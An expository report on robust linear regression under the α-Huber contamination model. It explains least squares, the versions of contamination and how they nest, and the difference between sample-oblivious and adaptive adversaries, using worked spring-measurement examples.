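# The α-Huber contamination model for robust linear regression, and why least squares fails under it

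## Linear regression, least squares and what a corrupted sample is

Linear regression estimates how one quantity depends on others when the dependence is, at least roughly, a weighted sum. An economist might use it to model a household's spending from its income and size. Here spending is called the response, income and size are the features, and their weights are the coefficients. The usual way to find the coefficients is least squares, which Legendre published in 1805 and Gauss in 1809. Robust statistics studies what happens to such methods when some of the data do not come from the assumed process. In 1964 Peter Huber gave this problem the form that much later work uses, in which each sample comes from the assumed model with probability 1−α and from somewhere else with probability α.

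### The linear model and the least-squares fit

A sample is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d features and y is a single response. The linear model assumes that

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε.

Here w* is a list of d fixed, unknown coefficients, and ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum of each feature times its coefficient. The noise ε has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is independent of x. The learner must estimate w* from n samples.

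Hang weights from a spring and measure how far it stretches. Suppose the spring gives 2 centimetres per kilogram, so that d = 1 and w* = 2, and suppose the person with the ruler misreads it by a few millimetres each time. Four readings might look like this (the last two columns belong to the fitted line, which comes next):

| Load x (kg) | True stretch (cm) | Noise ε | Reading y | Fitted stretch | Residual |
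|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.3 | 2.3 | 2.02 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.4 | 3.6 | 4.04 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 6 | +0.1 | 6.1 | 6.06 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 8 | +0.2 | 8.2 | 8.08 | +0.12 |

Whoever does the fitting sees only the loads and the readings.

For any candidate coefficients w, the residual of a sample is y − ⟨w, x⟩, the part of the response that the candidate leaves unexplained. Residuals are easy to confuse with noise. Noise is the distance from the true line, which nobody sees, and a residual is the distance from whatever line somebody has drawn. The squared loss of a sample is the square of its residual (many papers put a ½ in front, which does not change the answer). The least-squares solution ŵ is the w that makes the total

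L(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)²

as small as possible. As a function of w this total is a convex quadratic, shaped like a bowl, so its lowest point is where the gradient is zero. Each sample contributes −2(yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)xᵢ to the gradient. Setting the sum to zero and dropping the factor −2 gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨ŵ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ = 0, which rearranges to (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ) ŵ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

These are the normal equations, d linear equations in d unknowns. The d × d matrix on the left, Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, contains the products of features, summed over the samples. If it is invertible, the only solution is ŵ = (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. If it is not, more than one w attains the minimum, and Rigollet and Hütter's lecture notes, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), use a pseudoinverse to pick one.

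With a single feature, the formula reduces to Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², which for the spring is 60.6/30 = 2.02. The squared residuals sum to 0.288 for this fit and 0.30 for the true line. The fitted line's sum can never be larger than the true line's, because least squares minimizes over all candidate lines, including the true one, so a good fit to the data is weak evidence of a good estimate.

Putting the model in place of yᵢ shows where the error of 0.02 comes from:

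ŵ − w* = (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ.

The error depends on the features and the noise, not on w*. For the spring it is 0.6/30. As samples accumulate, the terms εᵢxᵢ have both signs, so they largely cancel, while the matrix of products keeps growing. Least squares works well on clean data because of this cancellation.

### Estimation error and prediction error

Norman, Weinberger and Levy (2022), in *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution*, set two goals for a learner whose data may contain corrupted samples. One is estimation, where the learner wants the distance ‖w − w*‖ to be small. The other is prediction, where the learner wants a small value of

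F(w) = E[½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)²], with (x, y) drawn from P,

and P is the distribution of clean samples. The learner trains on whatever data arrive, but the test is on clean data only. A fit that reproduces the corrupted responses faithfully earns nothing for it.

Expanding the square connects the two goals. The cross term between the noise and the features averages to zero, which leaves

F(w) − F(w*) = ½ E[⟨w − w*, x⟩²].

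So w* is the best linear predictor, and the excess prediction error is a weighted distance from w*. The weights are larger in directions where the features are typically larger.

When the features are redundant, the prediction error can be small even though the estimation error is large. Suppose each load on the spring is recorded twice, once in kilograms and once as a count of one-kilogram weights. The coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) then give identical predictions, although the first two are about 2.8 apart. They cannot be distinguished from any amount of such data, and predicting on loads of the same kind does not require it. If the features vary in every direction, a good predictor must also be a good estimate. *High-Dimensional Statistics* bounds the squared estimation error by the squared prediction error at the sample points, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of (1/n)Σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.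 That eigenvalue is the mean squared size of the features in the direction where they are smallest. For the loads recorded twice it is zero, so the bound gives no information.

### Noisy fits and wrong fits

Suppose a second person repeats the four spring measurements and gets a slope of 1.97 where the first got 2.02. The scatter between such repetitions is variance, and it shrinks as the number of readings grows. Now suppose instead that the ruler's centimetres are too short, so that every reading comes out 10 per cent too high. The slopes then scatter around 2.2, and with ten million readings the fit sits at 2.2 almost exactly. This is bias, and more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. (Textbooks usually define bias as the gap between the truth and the average estimate over repeated data sets of a fixed size. The gap that matters most under corruption is the one that remains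 with infinite data.)

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the number of samples grows. Least squares is consistent on clean data. Dividing both sides of the normal equations by n turns the sums into averages, which converge to expectations, so ŵ approaches E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[yx]. Under the linear model, E[yx] equals E[xxᵀ]w* + E[εx], and the last term is zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the features. The limit is therefore w*. Anything that gives y − ⟨w*, x⟩ a non-zero average product with the features shifts this limit, and more samples from the same source do not correct the error.

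### The intercept and centred features

Suppose someone mounts the ruler half a centimetre too high, so that every reading increases by 0.5. The true relation is now y = 2x + 0.5 plus noise. This line misses the origin, and the constant 0.5 is its intercept. To fit an intercept by least squares, we usually add a feature that equals 1 for every sample and use its coefficient as the intercept, which raises d by one.

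Leaving out the intercept can distort the slope. For the four shifted readings, the best line through the origin has slope 2.19. The best line with an intercept has slope 2.02, the same as before the shift, and its intercept of 0.5 accounts for the offset.

Features are centred if their mean is zero, and one can centre any sample by subtracting the average from each feature. The four loads become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Adding the same constant to every response then changes Σxᵢyᵢ by that constant times the sum of the centred loads, which is zero. A uniform shift of the responses therefore has no effect on the slope when the features are centred, and fitting an intercept amounts to centring them first. This is mostly a convenience for clean data, but it matters much more when an adversary causes the shift.

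### Why least squares is the standard choice

Scale the features so that each has mean square one and no two are correlated. For large n, the matrix Σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ is then close to n times the identity, and ŵ − w* is close to (1/n)Σᵢεᵢxᵢ. Each of its d coordinates is an average of n independent terms with mean zero and variance σ², so each has variance σ²/n. Adding up the coordinates gives an expected squared distance of about σ²d/n, and a typical distance of order

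σ√(d/n).

With σ = 1, ten features and a thousand samples, that is 0.1. Halving it takes four thousand samples.

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that least squares is exactly minimax optimal on clean data: among all estimators, it has the smallest worst-case expected excess prediction error over all possible w*. The result needs n ≥ d and features that do not fall on any fixed hyperplane through the origin with positive probability. It holds for every such feature distribution and every noise level, and the noise need not be Gaussian. Without the factor ½, the error is σ²d/(n−d−1) for centred Gaussian features, and the worst-case error is at least σ²d/(n−d+1) for any feature distribution. In the example with ten features and a thousand samples, both numbers are about 0.0101. With only twenty samples they are 1.11 and 0.91, about twice the 0.5 given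 by σ²d/n, so that simple rate is a good approximation only when n is well above d.

The guarantee has limits even on clean data. Someone who knows in advance that w* is probably small can beat least squares by shrinking the estimate towards zero. The guarantee also covers only the average error. Mourtada warns that least squares may perform poorly under heavy-tailed noise, where very large values are not that rare, if one wants an error bound that holds with high confidence.

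Work on contaminated data also uses the clean rate as a benchmark. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers Gaussian features and two kinds of contamination. In both cases, the best possible estimators, which are not least squares, still achieve error of order σ√(d/n) when the corrupted fraction α is at most √(d/n).

### Corrupted samples

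A corrupted sample is one that does not come from the linear model. In the simplest version only the response is off, and one can write

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε + b,

where the corruption b is zero for clean samples. This looks like a second helping of noise, but noise has mean zero and a known scale, and b need have neither. The model limits how often b differs from zero. It does not limit how large b is.

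Norman and colleagues list malfunctioning sensors, extreme events and deliberate attacks as causes of corruption. A loose wire can add a jolt to some readings. Someone who would profit from wrong coefficients can alter a few records or submit false ones. The most mundane cause is probably a unit error. If the person measuring the spring records the last reading in millimetres instead of centimetres, the table has 82 instead of 8.2, so b = 73.8 and the fitted slope rises from 2.02 to 11.86.

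A well-known case of this kind is a record of telephone calls in Belgium, with one number for each year from 1950 to 1973. Tel Aviv University's *Belgium phone calls data* fits a straight line to it in several ways. Least squares puts the growth at 5.04 units a year. Three methods that resist outliers strongly (Tukey's bi-square, least trimmed squares and least median of squares) put it between 1.10 and 1.16. For 1973 the least-squares line predicts about 108, and the least-trimmed-squares line about 28. According to RDocumentation's *telephone*, a help page for the same data, the outliers come from mistakes in recording units between 1964 and 1969. (The two pages do not agree on the unit of the series either: one has millions of calls, the other tens of millions.)

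The problem is not visible in the least-squares output. The slope has a p-value of 0.006, which most readers would take as good evidence of a real trend of about that size. Methods designed to handle outliers can fail too. On the same series, the Huber fit gives a slope of 2.04, and Hampel's robust method gives 4.82, hardly better than least squares.

Six bad years out of twenty-four and one bad reading out of four are both a quarter of the data. Most data sets are much larger and have a smaller share of bad samples. Suppose that each sample is corrupted with a small probability α, and that the number of samples grows without limit. Does least squares merely become noisier, or does it converge to the wrong coefficients, and if so, how far from w* can they be?

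## The α-Huber contamination model

The answer depends on how often corrupted samples turn up and on what they can look like. The α-Huber contamination model fixes the first with a single number and leaves the second almost entirely open. Under this model each sample (x, y) comes independently from the mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ.

As before, P is the distribution of clean samples. Q is the distribution of corrupted samples, and in the broadest version of the model it can be any distribution over pairs (x, y).

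### The hidden coin

One can generate a sample from the mixture in three steps:

1. Toss a coin that lands on "corrupted" with probability α and on "clean" otherwise.
2. On "clean", draw the pair (x, y) from P. On "corrupted", draw it from Q.
3. Give (x, y) to the learner and throw away the result of the toss.

Each sample is corrupted independently with probability α, so the number of corrupted samples is random, with mean αn and standard deviation √(nα(1−α)). With α = 0.05 and n = 1000, about 50 samples are corrupted, give or take 7, and roughly 95 per cent of such data sets have between 36 and 64. With a million samples the count is 50,000, give or take 218, so the corrupted fraction is typically much closer to α. Some papers instead let the adversary corrupt exactly αn samples.

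The share of corrupted samples varies more in small data sets. With four samples and α = 0.05, there is an 81 per cent chance that none is corrupted. There is also a tiny chance, αⁿ for n samples, that all of them are. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, construct an interval for a single coefficient and show that its expected length is infinite in the worst case, because every sample is corrupted with probability αⁿ and the corrupted values can be arbitrarily large. Their guarantee on the length therefore holds with high probability, not on average.

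The mixture combines probabilities, not measurements. If the clean reading at 4 kg is 8.2 cm and the corrupted one is 82, the learner gets 8.2 or 82 and never something in between. Expectations do combine. For any function f of a sample,

E[f(x, y)] = (1 − α) E_P[f(x, y)] + α E_Q[f(x, y)],

so with α = 0.05 the average reading at that load is 0.95 × 8.2 + 0.05 × 82 = 11.89. Least squares works with averages of products, and this identity governs what contamination does to them.

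If the learner could see the tosses, it could delete the 50 corrupted samples and run least squares on the other 950, losing only 5 per cent of the data. Without the tosses, one could at best calculate the probability that each sample is corrupted. Suppose that clean readings at 4 kg are normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 0.3, that corrupted readings are uniform between 0 and 100, and that α = 0.05. By Bayes' rule, a reading of 8.2 is corrupted with probability about 1 in 2000, a reading of 9.2 with probability 0.54, and a reading of 82 almost certainly. But this calculation requires w* and Q, which the learner does not know.

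The learner cannot work out α from the data either. Take a mixture with 5 per cent of its samples from Q, and let Q′ be a distribution that is half P and half Q. Then

0.95 P + 0.05 Q = 0.90 P + 0.10 Q′,

so the same data are 5 per cent contaminated on one description and 10 per cent on the other. Xie and colleagues make the general point that nobody can learn the fraction from data when Q is arbitrary. It is safest to read α as an upper limit on the corrupted share. The equation also shows that a draw from the contaminating distribution need not look wrong, since half the draws from Q′ are perfectly good samples.

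### Where the mixture comes from

Huber (2002) points out in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics* that Simon Newcomb modelled measurement errors with mixtures of normal distributions as early as 1886. In 1960 John Tukey showed how little contamination it takes to overturn the standard advice on measuring spread. As Kafadar (2003) recounts in *John Tukey and Robustness*, statisticians had two common measures, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation. Edgeworth had argued for the mean deviation, but Fisher's theory of maximum likelihood seemed to settle the debate in favour of the standard deviation. On normal data the mean deviation has a relative efficiency of 88 per cent, so it needs about 14 per cent more observations to be as precise as the standard deviation.

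Tukey then took the mixture

(1 − α) N(0, 1) + α N(0, 9)

and let α run from 0 to ½. The second distribution has the same centre as the first and three times the standard deviation. He set the problem as a quiz: as the wider distribution comes in, does the mean deviation gain or lose ground? Readers had to turn over two pages for the answer. It gains, and very fast. Tukey put the point at which it overtakes the standard deviation at α = 0.018, and Huber later corrected this to 0.0018, or about two observations in a thousand. The precision of a standard deviation depends on the fourth powers of the observations, and the fourth powers from the wide distribution are on average 81 times those from the narrow one.

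Nobody would spot two such observations in a plot of a thousand. Tukey was concerned with what he called "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", and Huber regards recognizing this problem as Tukey's most decisive contribution to the field.

Tukey fully specified the contaminating distribution. Huber, who started work on robustness in 1961 and learned much from Tukey's unpublished papers, left it unspecified in 1964. He considered the problem of estimating an unknown centre, with no features, from observations whose errors follow (1 − α)Φ + αH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution, α is known and H is unknown. For his main result he also assumed that H is symmetric, and asked which estimator has the smallest variance in large samples under the worst possible H.

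Huber restricted H to symmetric distributions because, if H can be asymmetric, several values of the centre fit the same contaminated distribution, and the data do not determine the quantity he was trying to estimate. He treated non-symmetric H separately and thought the ambiguity was small when α is small. He later wrote that good data in the physical sciences typically fit a mixture with between 1 and 10 per cent contamination.

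### Four versions for regression

Huber's problem is a linear regression whose only feature equals 1 for every sample, so w* is the centre and only the response can be corrupted. When features vary, a corrupted sample can have a bad response, bad features or both, and a bad response may or may not depend on the features. Researchers have studied all of these cases under the same or similar names. The table describes the four main versions, again using the example of a spring that stretches 2 cm per kilogram.

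| Version | Features of a corrupted sample | Response of a corrupted sample | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Whole-pair contamination | Anything | Anything | A clerk copies in a row from another experiment: 40 kg, 3 cm |
| (b) Clean features, dependent response | Same distribution as clean ones | Comes from a distribution Qₓ that can differ for each x | Someone records millimetres as centimetres: 82 for 8.2 |
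| (c) Feature-independent corruption | Same distribution as clean ones | ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε + b, with b independent of x | A loose wire adds 5 cm at any load |
| (d) Replaced response | Same distribution as clean ones | A value unrelated to x | The gauge sticks and shows 99.9 |

In version (c), the fraction of corrupted samples is P(b ≠ 0) = α. The other versions can also be written with an additive b, but then b depends on the features. The unit error adds nine times the correct reading, which is 20.7 for the 1 kg load and 73.8 for the 4 kg load. The stuck gauge always gives the same response, so b changes with the load, from about 97.9 at 1 kg to 91.9 at 4 kg. If the load never varied, versions (b), (c) and (d) would be the same, which is why Huber's original problem did not need the distinction.

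Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, trace version (c) to work by Candès and Tao in 2005 on correcting errors in transmitted messages, and list face recognition and the repair of damaged images among its uses. They study the case with no ordinary noise, where every clean response lies exactly on the true line.

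Papers on version (c) differ slightly in how they define the corruption. Norman and colleagues add b to the ordinary noise. The 2026 comparison by Diakonikolas and colleagues replaces the noise with the corruption, so a corrupted response is ⟨w*, x⟩ + γ, where γ can have any distribution. The second formulation is slightly broader. It includes the first, because γ can have the distribution of ε + b, and it also allows γ to be a constant such as 5, whereas adding an independent b always leaves the scatter of ε.

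### Which version contains which

One contamination model contains another if it allows every data distribution that the other allows, for the same w* and α. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare seven contamination models for Gaussian features, including the four above.

Version (b) contains (c), where Qₓ is the distribution of ⟨w*, x⟩ + γ, and (d), where Qₓ is the same for every x. Unless w* is zero, neither (c) nor (d) contains the other, because the loose wire's corrupted readings rise with the load, which is impossible in (d), and the stuck gauge's do not, which is impossible in (c).

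Version (a) is strictly more general than (b). It contains (b) because Q can have clean features. It also allows Q to put every corrupted sample at 40 kg, so the learner sees far too many loads of 40 kg. This can't happen in (b), where the loads always follow their clean distribution.

So (c) and (d) both lie inside (b), which lies inside (a). A guarantee for a method in one version also holds in every version inside it, so a method that works in (a) works in all four. An impossibility result for one version also holds in every version that contains it.

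Two of the remaining models lie between these steps or beside them. In the first, the features are clean but the probability of corruption depends on x, and only its average has to equal α. Suppose 5 per cent of the loads are above 10 kg and the clerk confuses units for exactly those. Then 5 per cent of the samples are corrupted, but no clean reading of a heavy load remains. This cannot happen in version (b), where the coin has the same bias at every load, so 95 per cent of the readings of heavy loads stay clean. The non-uniform model contains (b), but it neither contains (a) nor lies inside it.

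The second model lies between (b) and (a). It allows corrupted samples to have unusual features, but at every x, α times the density of corrupted features must not exceed the density of clean ones. The model looks artificial, and Diakonikolas and colleagues include it because of a mistake in a 2020 proof. The proof was meant to show that no method can do better in (b) than in (a), even though the features in (b) are clean. But the contamination it used changed the distribution of the features, so it belonged to the intermediate model and the proof does not apply to (b). The 2026 paper gives an estimator that beats the supposed limit.

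Dalalyan and Thompson had made a similar mistake the year before. They studied clean features with an arbitrary set of αn corrupted responses, and used a lower bound for version (a) to argue that their error rate was optimal. Their model does not contain version (a), so the bound does not apply to it. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the rate is nevertheless optimal in that model. Of the seven models, version (b) is the strongest that permits a consistent estimator when α is a small constant.

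### The name in the regression literature

Norman and colleagues use the name "α-Huber contamination model" for version (c), although the general mixture they write, (1−α)P + αQ, looks like version (a). Their analysis is of version (c) because their proofs treat b, ε and x as independent. Corrupted samples therefore have the same feature distribution as clean ones, so Q is far from arbitrary.

The proof relies on the corruption b being independent of the features. One step holds b fixed, averages over the features, and uses the fact that centred features average to zero. This step fails if, for example, corrupted samples get b = +100 when the feature is positive and b = −100 when it is negative, which version (b) allows. The features still average to zero overall, but their average is positive among the samples with b = +100. The paper's guarantee of vanishing error for any α below 1 therefore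 applies only to feature-independent corruption.

Xie and colleagues also write "Huber's contamination model" for version (c). The name is more justified here because they apply the mixture to the noise alone: each noise term comes from (1−α)N(0, 1) + αQ, independently of the features. This is Huber's 1964 distribution, except that Q need not be symmetric. In the 2026 comparison, "Huber contamination" means version (a). Readers can tell the versions apart by checking whether Q is a distribution over pairs, responses or single noise terms.

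### Total-variation contamination

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the total-variation model, the data can come from any distribution R within distance α of P. Every Huber mixture qualifies, because its distance from P is α times the distance between P and Q, and the distance between P and Q is at most 1.

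The converse is false, and the reason is easiest to see from a test for membership. A distribution R is a Huber mixture with clean part P exactly when

R(A) ≥ (1 − α) P(A) for every event A.

A mixture R = (1−α)P + αQ satisfies R(A) ≥ (1−α)P(A) for every event A because αQ(A) is never negative. Conversely, if the inequality holds, then R − (1−α)P is non-negative and has total mass α, and dividing it by α gives Q. So in Huber's model the adversary can add samples but cannot selectively remove clean ones. The share of every kind of clean sample shrinks by the same factor, 1 − α.

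If loads above 10 kg make up 5 per cent of the clean samples, a total-variation adversary with α = 0.05 can replace all of them with arbitrary data. Under Huber contamination, at least 4.75 per cent of the data are still clean samples with these heavy loads. They are worth keeping because the same misreading distorts the slope less at a heavy load than at a light one.

The total-variation model is the largest of the seven and contains both the non-uniform model and version (a). It appeared a year after Huber's first paper. Since 2016, researchers have also used a "strong contamination" model, in which the adversary sees the samples before removing some and adding others.

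Neither model covers every small deviation. If the person reading the spring rounds to the nearest millimetre, every reading is a whole number of millimetres, which has probability zero under Gaussian noise. The total-variation distance between rounded and unrounded readings is therefore 1, the largest possible, although fine rounding does almost no harm. A second model in Huber's 1964 paper handles this case by limiting the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, which is small when the rounding is fine.

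### Heavy-tailed noise and the Huber loss

Heavy-tailed noise also produces extreme responses, but it is part of the clean model. All samples follow the same distribution, the noise is independent of the features, and a very large residual comes from an unlikely draw of the noise. Under contamination, some samples follow a different distribution, about which the learner knows nothing.

Tukey's mixture is both a Huber mixture and a symmetric noise distribution with somewhat heavy tails. Its variance is 1 + 8α, which is 1.4 at α = 0.05, so the typical error of least squares is about 18 per cent larger than with standard normal noise, but it still goes to zero as the sample grows. Huber's model is hard because Q can be any distribution, and an analysis that fixes Q as a wider normal distribution loses that generality. Heavy tails and contamination can also occur together. Xie and colleagues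 note that their method still works when the clean noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which has neither a mean nor a variance, and a share α of the noise terms is also corrupted.

Statisticians have disagreed about how heavy the tails of realistic distributions are. When several of them compared estimators at Princeton in 1970–71, Huber had to persuade Tukey to add the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Tukey thought too close to the normal to be worth including. A few months later a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too long-tailed to be of practical interest.

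The Huber contamination model describes how the data are generated, while the Huber loss is a function that a learner can minimize in place of the squared loss. The loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. The model and the loss share a name because Huber found that minimizing such a loss is the best solution to his 1964 problem, with the switch from quadratic to linear depending on α. A learner can also use the Huber loss on clean data, or handle Huber-contaminated data with other methods.

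### Conflicting notation

The notation varies, as do the names. In this report, α is the probability that a sample is corrupted and ε is the ordinary noise. Much of the literature instead uses ε for the corrupted fraction and α for something else.

| Work | Corrupted fraction | Other letters that cause confusion | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | α | ε is the noise, b the corruption, T the number of samples | (c) |
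| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026 | ε | α is the probability that a bound fails, p the number of features, β the coefficients | All four, and three more |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025 | 1 − α | α is the clean fraction, β the coefficients | (c), without noise |
| Xie and colleagues | ε | α is the probability that the interval misses, b the coefficients | (c) |
| Kafadar, on Tukey | ε | None | No features |

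The 2025 paper is the easiest to misread because its α is the fraction of clean data, not corrupted data. According to the paper, the best known fast algorithms need on the order of d/α² samples. With 5 per cent corruption, α is 0.95 and the formula gives about 1.1d. Using 0.05 instead gives 400d, which is the figure for 95 per cent corruption.

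## The oblivious adversary

The mixture (1 − α)P + αQ doesn't specify who chooses Q or what they know when they choose it. Researchers model the choice as made by an adversary who wants the learner's error to be as large as possible. This model is useful even when nobody is attacking the data, because a method that works against every Q the adversary could choose also works when Q describes errors caused by a loose wire or a careless clerk.

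### The order of play

The game runs as follows:

1. The clean distribution P comes first. It consists of w*, the distribution of the features and the distribution of the noise, and the adversary knows all three.
2. The learner commits to a method, such as least squares. The adversary knows the method too.
3. The adversary chooses Q.
4. The n samples come independently from the mixture.
5. The learner applies the method to them and gets an estimate of w*.

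Before any data are drawn, the adversary knows more about their distribution than the learner ever will. In the spring example, the adversary knows that the spring stretches 2 cm per kilogram, how often each load comes up and how large the reading errors tend to be. But the adversary never sees the sample itself, so it doesn't know that the third load was 3 kg, that its reading was 0.1 cm too high, or which coin tosses landed on "corrupted".

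Because the adversary moves after the learner, it can choose Q to exploit a weak point in the learner's method. For example, if the learner plans to throw away every reading above 50 cm, the adversary can choose a Q that consists of readings of 49 cm.

### Two meanings of "oblivious"

Norman and colleagues call an adversary of this kind oblivious because it cannot see the realised samples. Other authors use the same word for corruption that is independent of the features. The two properties are easy to confuse, so we call an adversary sample-oblivious if it fixes the corruption before the samples are drawn, and we call corruption feature-independent if it is independent of x.

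Suppose the adversary writes this rule before the draw and never looks at the data: if a sample is corrupted, set y = 1000x, where x is that sample's load. This adversary is sample-oblivious, but the corruption b = 998x − ε still depends heavily on the feature. It is about 998 at 1 kg and 3992 at 4 kg.

All four combinations of the two properties are possible:

| What the adversary does | Fixed before the draw? | Independent of the features? |
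|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 cm to every corrupted reading | Yes | Yes |
| Sets every corrupted reading to 1000x | Yes | No |
| Looks at the noise terms and adds 5 cm where they are largest | No | Yes |
| Looks at the loads and adds 30 cm at the heaviest | No | No |

Norman and colleagues sort earlier work by whether the adversary sees the samples. They write that the error may not vanish with any amount of data if the adversary sees them, but can vanish for any corrupted fraction otherwise. Under whole-pair contamination, however, an error of order σα remains even with infinite data, although the adversary does not see the samples. The results that hold for every α below 1 also require the corruption to be independent of the features. For example, if the adversary sets y = 1000x with α = ½ and there is no noise, half the samples lie on a line of slope 2 and half on a line of slope 1000, and the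 data cannot reveal which line is true.

The main regression papers use "oblivious" differently. Norman and colleagues define the adversary as blind to the sample, but their proofs also need the corruption to be independent of the features. Diakonikolas and colleagues use "oblivious" for feature-independent corruption in both their 2025 paper on noiseless regression and their 2026 comparison of contamination models. The 2026 paper calls corruption "adaptive" if its distribution depends on the features. By that definition, corruption that sets y = 1000x is adaptive, although the adversary chooses this rule without seeing any samples.

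In the wider literature on robust statistics, "adaptive" and "oblivious" usually describe whether the adversary has seen the data. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) define three adversaries this way in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*. The adaptive adversary inspects the n clean samples and then replaces αn of them. The oblivious adversary commits to αn replacements before the samples are drawn, and may coordinate them. Huber's adversary, the weakest, can choose only a distribution Q from which the corrupted samples are drawn independently. From here on, "adaptive" refers to an adversary who has seen the data.

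### Choosing which samples to spoil

An adaptive adversary can pick the samples where corruption does the most harm. Suppose ten loads on the spring weigh 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 and 20 kg, and the readings have no noise, so least squares finds a slope of exactly 2 before any corruption. The adversary may add 30 cm to one reading.

Adding b to the reading at load xₖ changes the slope by b·xₖ/Σxᵢ², where Σxᵢ² is 685 here. If the adversary spoils the 20 kg reading, the slope rises by 30 × 20/685 = 0.88, to 2.88. Spoiling the 1 kg reading raises it by only 0.04. The average load is 6.5 kg, so spoiling a randomly chosen reading raises the slope by 0.28 on average, about a third of the increase from spoiling the 20 kg reading.

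A sample-oblivious adversary can imitate part of this strategy if the rules let the probability of corruption vary with the load. Suppose that a tenth of all loads weigh 20 kg, and the adversary decides in advance to corrupt those. In ten draws, there is a 35 per cent chance that no 20 kg load comes up, in which case the adversary corrupts nothing, whereas an adaptive adversary would corrupt the heaviest load drawn. But in a million draws, about 100,000 loads weigh 20 kg, give or take 300, and the oblivious adversary does almost exactly what an adaptive one would.

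This suggests that seeing the data matters less as the sample grows, though not for every method. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple counterexample. The data are tosses of a fair coin, and the method outputs "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With ten thousand tosses, this happens in about one data set in a hundred. A slight change in the coin's bias barely affects that probability, so a sample-oblivious adversary with a small α can do very little. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and force either answer by turning over at most 50 coins.

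Nobody would use such a method, but it shows what an adaptive adversary can exploit. Blanc and colleagues describe the two adversaries as differing in the order of the phrases "for every corruption" and "with high probability over the sample". Against a sample-oblivious adversary, a method must succeed for every corrupted distribution, with high probability over the sample. Against an adaptive adversary, it must succeed, with high probability over the clean sample, for every permitted corruption of that sample. They ask when one can swap the order of the two phrases.

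### Methods that rely on averages

Their first answer concerns statistical-query algorithms. These algorithms use only averages of bounded functions over the data, each accurate to within a tolerance τ, and may choose each function based on earlier averages. Blanc and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm withstands sample-oblivious adversaries, it also withstands adaptive ones, as long as the sample is large enough to compute the averages accurately. The required sample size is proportional to the number of averages and to 1/τ², up to a logarithmic factor.

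The proof for a single average has two steps:

- If the function takes values between −1 and 1, replacing one sample out of n changes its average by at most 2/n. The highest average that an adaptive adversary can produce is therefore nearly the same for almost all clean data sets.
- The expected value of this highest average cannot exceed what a sample-oblivious adversary can achieve. Imagine drawing a clean data set, corrupting it as the adaptive adversary would, and picking one sample from the result at random. The distribution of that sample is one that the sample-oblivious adversary may choose.

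The class of algorithms includes many forms of gradient descent, and Blanc and colleagues knew of no method with proven robustness to adversarial noise that could not be written in this form. The coin-counting method is outside the class because its answer depends on the exact count rather than an approximate average.

The second answer covers all algorithms but only one type of corruption, in which the adversary adds samples without changing the clean ones. The sample-oblivious version is Huber's mixture. In the adaptive version, which security researchers call data poisoning, the adversary sees the clean samples and then adds points until these make up a share α of the total. Blanc and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent if the learner collects more data and uses a random part of it. They apply this to a method for selecting relevant features, which Deng and colleagues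 had found often fails if the adversary sees the data and succeeds otherwise. Random subsampling would repair the method.

### The general equivalence

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) extends the result to all algorithms and a very broad family of corruptions. It describes each type of corruption by a cost function, which assigns a cost to changing any one sample into any other. Leaving a sample unchanged has cost 0, and an infinite cost forbids a change. The average cost must be at most 1, taken over the actual data for the adaptive adversary and over the distribution for the sample-oblivious adversary. If every change has cost 1/α, the adaptive adversary can alter any αn samples, and the sample-oblivious one can choose any distribution within total-variation distance α of P.

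Now take a method that needs n samples to withstand the sample-oblivious adversary. To make it withstand the adaptive adversary with the same price list, the learner does the following:

1. Collect a much larger sample, of size m.
2. Let the adversary inspect all m samples and corrupt them.
3. Pick n of the m samples uniformly at random, without replacement.
4. Run the original method on these n samples and ignore the rest.

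After subsampling, the share of corrupted samples is still about α. Subsampling works because the adversary has to act before anyone knows which samples the method will use. In the coin example, the adversary can still make the number of heads among all m tosses a multiple of 100, but cannot control the number among the n subsampled tosses.

Blanc and Valiant prove that it is enough to have m of order

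n⁴(ln D)²/δ⁴.

Here δ is the most that the probability of any outcome may differ between the two settings, and D is the number of values the adversary may change a given sample to.

We can't prove this by matching each adaptive adversary with one sample-oblivious adversary who produces the same subsamples, because some adaptive adversaries have no match. Suppose the clean data are fair coin tosses and α = ½. The adaptive adversary checks which side is in the majority and turns over all the other coins, so the data are all heads or all tails, each with probability ½. Independent draws from a single distribution can't always agree and still be heads half the time. But we can reproduce this pattern by first choosing at random between two sample-oblivious adversaries, one who makes every toss heads and one who makes every toss tails.

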